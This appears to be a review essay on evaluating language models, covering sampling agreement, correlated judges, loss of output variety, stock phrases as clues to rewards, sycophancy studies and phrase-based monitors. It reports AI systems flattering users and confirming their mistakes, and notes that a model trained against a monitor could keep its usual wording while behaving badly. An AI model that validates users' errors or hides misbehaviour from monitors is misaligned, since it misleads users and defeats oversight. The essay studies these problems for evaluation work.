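*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's answers is a sign that the answer is right, as people often assume. With 50 samples per question, agreement was correlated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was slightly more accurate.

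Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones will make fewer errors on these questions. But repeated sampling still shows only which answer a model gives most often. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, taking more samples won't correct it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that this kind of fixed preference accounted for essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers in the open-weight models it tested.

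Some software estimates a model's uncertainty from how much its answers differ. This method fails when the answers are all alike. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were worded so similarly that they counted as one, so right and wrong answers received the same uncertainty score of zero. Token probabilities still carried a weak signal. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the wrong one scored as less certain about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

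Agreement between different models should be better evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that independently trained models tend to make different mistakes, so their wrong answers scatter while the correct one gathers votes. But models also share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The effective number of independent judges is then

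10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones (1/0.21 ≈ 4.8). *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example from maths tutoring, where three models labelled pupils' mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human labels.

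Agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are true. The model may keep giving an answer because raters liked answers of that kind or because the answer is easy to continue from, and both reasons can apply to a false answer.

### Scores that miss narrowing

A metric that scores one answer at a time can't detect a loss of variety, because variety is a property of the whole set, so a hundred nearly identical essays can each earn a top mark. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for any failure during which every measurement in use still looks normal, and counts the loss of variety in training among the causes.

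Some metrics that use many answers also fail to detect when those answers are alike. A common one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It depends only on how often the model is right, so it is the same whether the correct solutions are all alike or all different. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers or SFT on the model's own shortest correct solutions.

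| Attempts allowed | Reinforcement learning | SFT on own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

The wording of correct solutions was 15% less varied after reinforcement learning. The less varied model scored higher on the test with one attempt, but there was no reliable difference with 8 or 32. No rater was involved, so it makes sense to check for reduced variety even when a model's rewards don't depend on wording.

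Testers need to compare a model's answers with one another to see how much they vary, then compare that variation with the variation in human answers or in those of an earlier version of the model. They also need more than one kind of prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about twelve topics, individual models' answers varied least on time, the topic that earlier work had used as its main example. Testers also should not assume that models vary less than people, since Skobelev and colleagues found some models more varied than the people they were meant to match.

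Measuring variety can also give an early warning. In one experiment in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of its outputs collapsed. The measure of variety reacted two weekly checks before accuracy did.

Whichever explanation is right, testers should measure how much phrasing narrows, but how developers should respond depends on the explanation. If familiar passages keep long answers coherent, developers who restore variety should check whether long answers get worse. If models use these passages only because training rewarded them, more varied wording should have no downside except a lower reward score.

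### Phrases as clues to a reward

Stock phrases are easy to count, so they can help auditors find a reward they would otherwise overlook. OpenAI, for example, traced the word "goblin" to the reward for its Nerdy personality. That word was harmless, but a similar search might uncover a reward that favours something more serious, such as agreeing with users who are wrong.

Why a phrase spread matters for oversight, because the phrase is evidence about a reward only if that reward favoured it. A phrase that spread because it helps a model organise long answers could appear under many different rewards. No reward favoured "textt" either, and a phrase that a model copied from another model's answers may reflect a reward used on that other model. Auditors should therefore treat a phrase as a lead and test it, for example by scoring the same answer with and without it.

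Deleting a repeated phrase removes a clue to its cause and may leave the cause in place. When OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, the instruction hid the habit without changing what the model had learned. Wu and colleagues warn in their October 2026 review of verbal tics that lists of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgments. A developer who bans "Great question!" may get fewer complaints while the model keeps endorsing bad plans in plainer language.

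It is safer to change the suspect reward first, retrain, and see whether the phrase fades without being filtered out. If it does, the auditors have evidence that they found the cause. OpenAI changed both the goblin reward and its training data, so auditors could not tell which change caused any later drop in mentions of goblins.

Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which the habit did harm. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o validate users too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it after standard evaluations and preference signals had failed to detect the problem. Preference ratings are a poor safeguard here because, as the review notes, answers that match a user's stated view often get higher ratings. OpenAI might have noticed the problem sooner by tracking how often the model used stock praise, but the review reports no such count.

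Auditors can instead score the behaviour directly. According to the review, Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations per model and rated sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Anthropic's definition covers excessive praise, agreement and contrition, so part of that small improvement could come from fewer stock compliments and apologies rather than from less agreement with mistakes.

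### Reading phrases of care and self-correction

Wu and colleagues propose measuring three things separately. Recurrence is the share of answers that contain a phrase. Appropriateness is whether a reader judges the phrase necessary in its context. Belief distortion is how the answer affects the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a mistake. An answer can open with a stock compliment and still correct the user's mistake, or avoid stock phrases and confirm it.

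*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), includes an experiment that varied tone and content separately. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts, each as the person most outside observers had judged to be wrong. Each participant then read an AI answer that either validated their behaviour or did not, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

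Validation raised people's sense of being in the right by about 62% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 28%. The style did not significantly affect either. Validation had the same but smaller effects, about 25% and 10%, on another 800 people who discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat.

Removing warm phrases from a validating answer would therefore probably do little to protect the reader. The study's 2025 preprint suggests it would be better to check whether the answer mentions the other person in the conflict or considers that person's point of view, since validating answers were less likely to do either.

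Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model on a warm style can make it less accurate. They had the replies in real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy and agreement from the warm model, while the original model corrects the mistake.

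Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, concise replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of individual answers while controlling whether those answers validated the reader. Ibrahim and colleagues changed a model's training, which affected both the content and the wording of its answers. Their definition of warmth also included validating language, so the model may have learned some agreement directly from the training examples. Warm wording doesn't prove that an answer is sycophantic,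 but a developer who trains a model to use it should test whether the model has become more willing to confirm mistakes.

A phrase that signals candour is evidence of honesty only if it is more common in honest answers. If a model writes "to be honest" in 30% of both its accurate and inaccurate answers, the phrase doesn't help a reader tell them apart. "Wait" is more informative because it is more common after an error, but models can also check their work without writing it. Readers should look for the check itself, such as a recalculated figure or a changed conclusion.

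This advice to readers holds under both explanations. Which one is correct matters to developers, because if "let me double-check" helps a model start checking, deleting the phrase could make its answers worse.

### Whether judges prefer conventional form

If the people and models that judge answers rate conventional writing higher, they may fail to flag formulaic prose or even encourage it. The closest evidence on people comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters favoured more typical text, though that text may also have been clearer. But people don't like every chatbot convention. Wu and colleagues cite research by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers often preferred less human-like output.

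People can also prefer an answer that serves them badly. In the conflict experiments, participants rated the validating answers higher in quality, although those answers made them less willing to put things right. Participants preferred agreeable content, which is different from preferring conventional form.

The most direct evidence about model judges comes from Peng and colleagues, who found that these judges prefer an unnecessary "not X, but Y". *Artificial Hivemind* also reports that reward models and model judges often match human ratings poorly when several answers are about equally good but people's tastes differ. In those cases, a judge that consistently prefers one style would push a model towards it.

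Close verdicts also change easily. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined the model judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. Only 32.7% of 496 prompts kept their original outcome when the judge was given each of seven alternative sets of instructions. Some of the changes were noise, since rerunning the judge with its original instructions changed 43% of the verdicts that had been exact ties but only about 5% of the clearest ones. In a smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instructions changed which answer the judge preferred in 5 of 20 cases.

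These two studies varied the judge's instructions but not the form of the answers. They suggest that a slight preference for familiar phrasing would matter most when two answers are otherwise close. A direct test would use four versions of each answer, with a correct and an incorrect version in both conventional and plain wording. Judges who chose the conventional incorrect version over the plain correct one would be favoring wording over correctness.

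Finding a strong preference for form would support the reward explanation by showing how useless phrases could earn a high score. It would also weaken the evidence from removal experiments that relied on model judges.

### When predictable wording helps

Testing a predictable model takes fewer samples. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Testers can therefore rely on fewer samples only if users get the same settings. Predictability also doesn't guarantee safety, since Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the four models but refused the smallest share of requests.

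Larsen found that models complied more often with requests they answered less consistently. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that nearly always refuses can become inconsistent only by sometimes complying. Inconsistent answers can still help testers find unclear rules. Llama's answers were unstable on 89% of the requests involving copyright and on none of the 15 involving self-harm.

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a model's wording. On school mathematics problems, Liu used them to set aside the half of the answers that looked least certain. Accuracy on the remaining half was 93.2%, compared with 84.4% overall. This is evidence that departures from a model's usual confidence help indicate whether its answers are correct, at least in mathematics.

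None of these studies tests whether answers that lack a model's usual phrases are more often bad. Even a good monitor that flagged such answers would raise many false alarms. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad answers and 1% of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged answers would be bad, but reviewers would still find 90% of the bad answers by reading about 1% of the total.

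If anchor spans keep an answer on course, a missing one may mean that the answer has gone off course, so the rest of it needs checking. If the spans only reflect a reward, a missing one may mean that the prompt is unlike those used in training, which makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. In either case, developers should avoid training the model against the monitor's flags, because it could learn to keep its usual wording while behaving badly.
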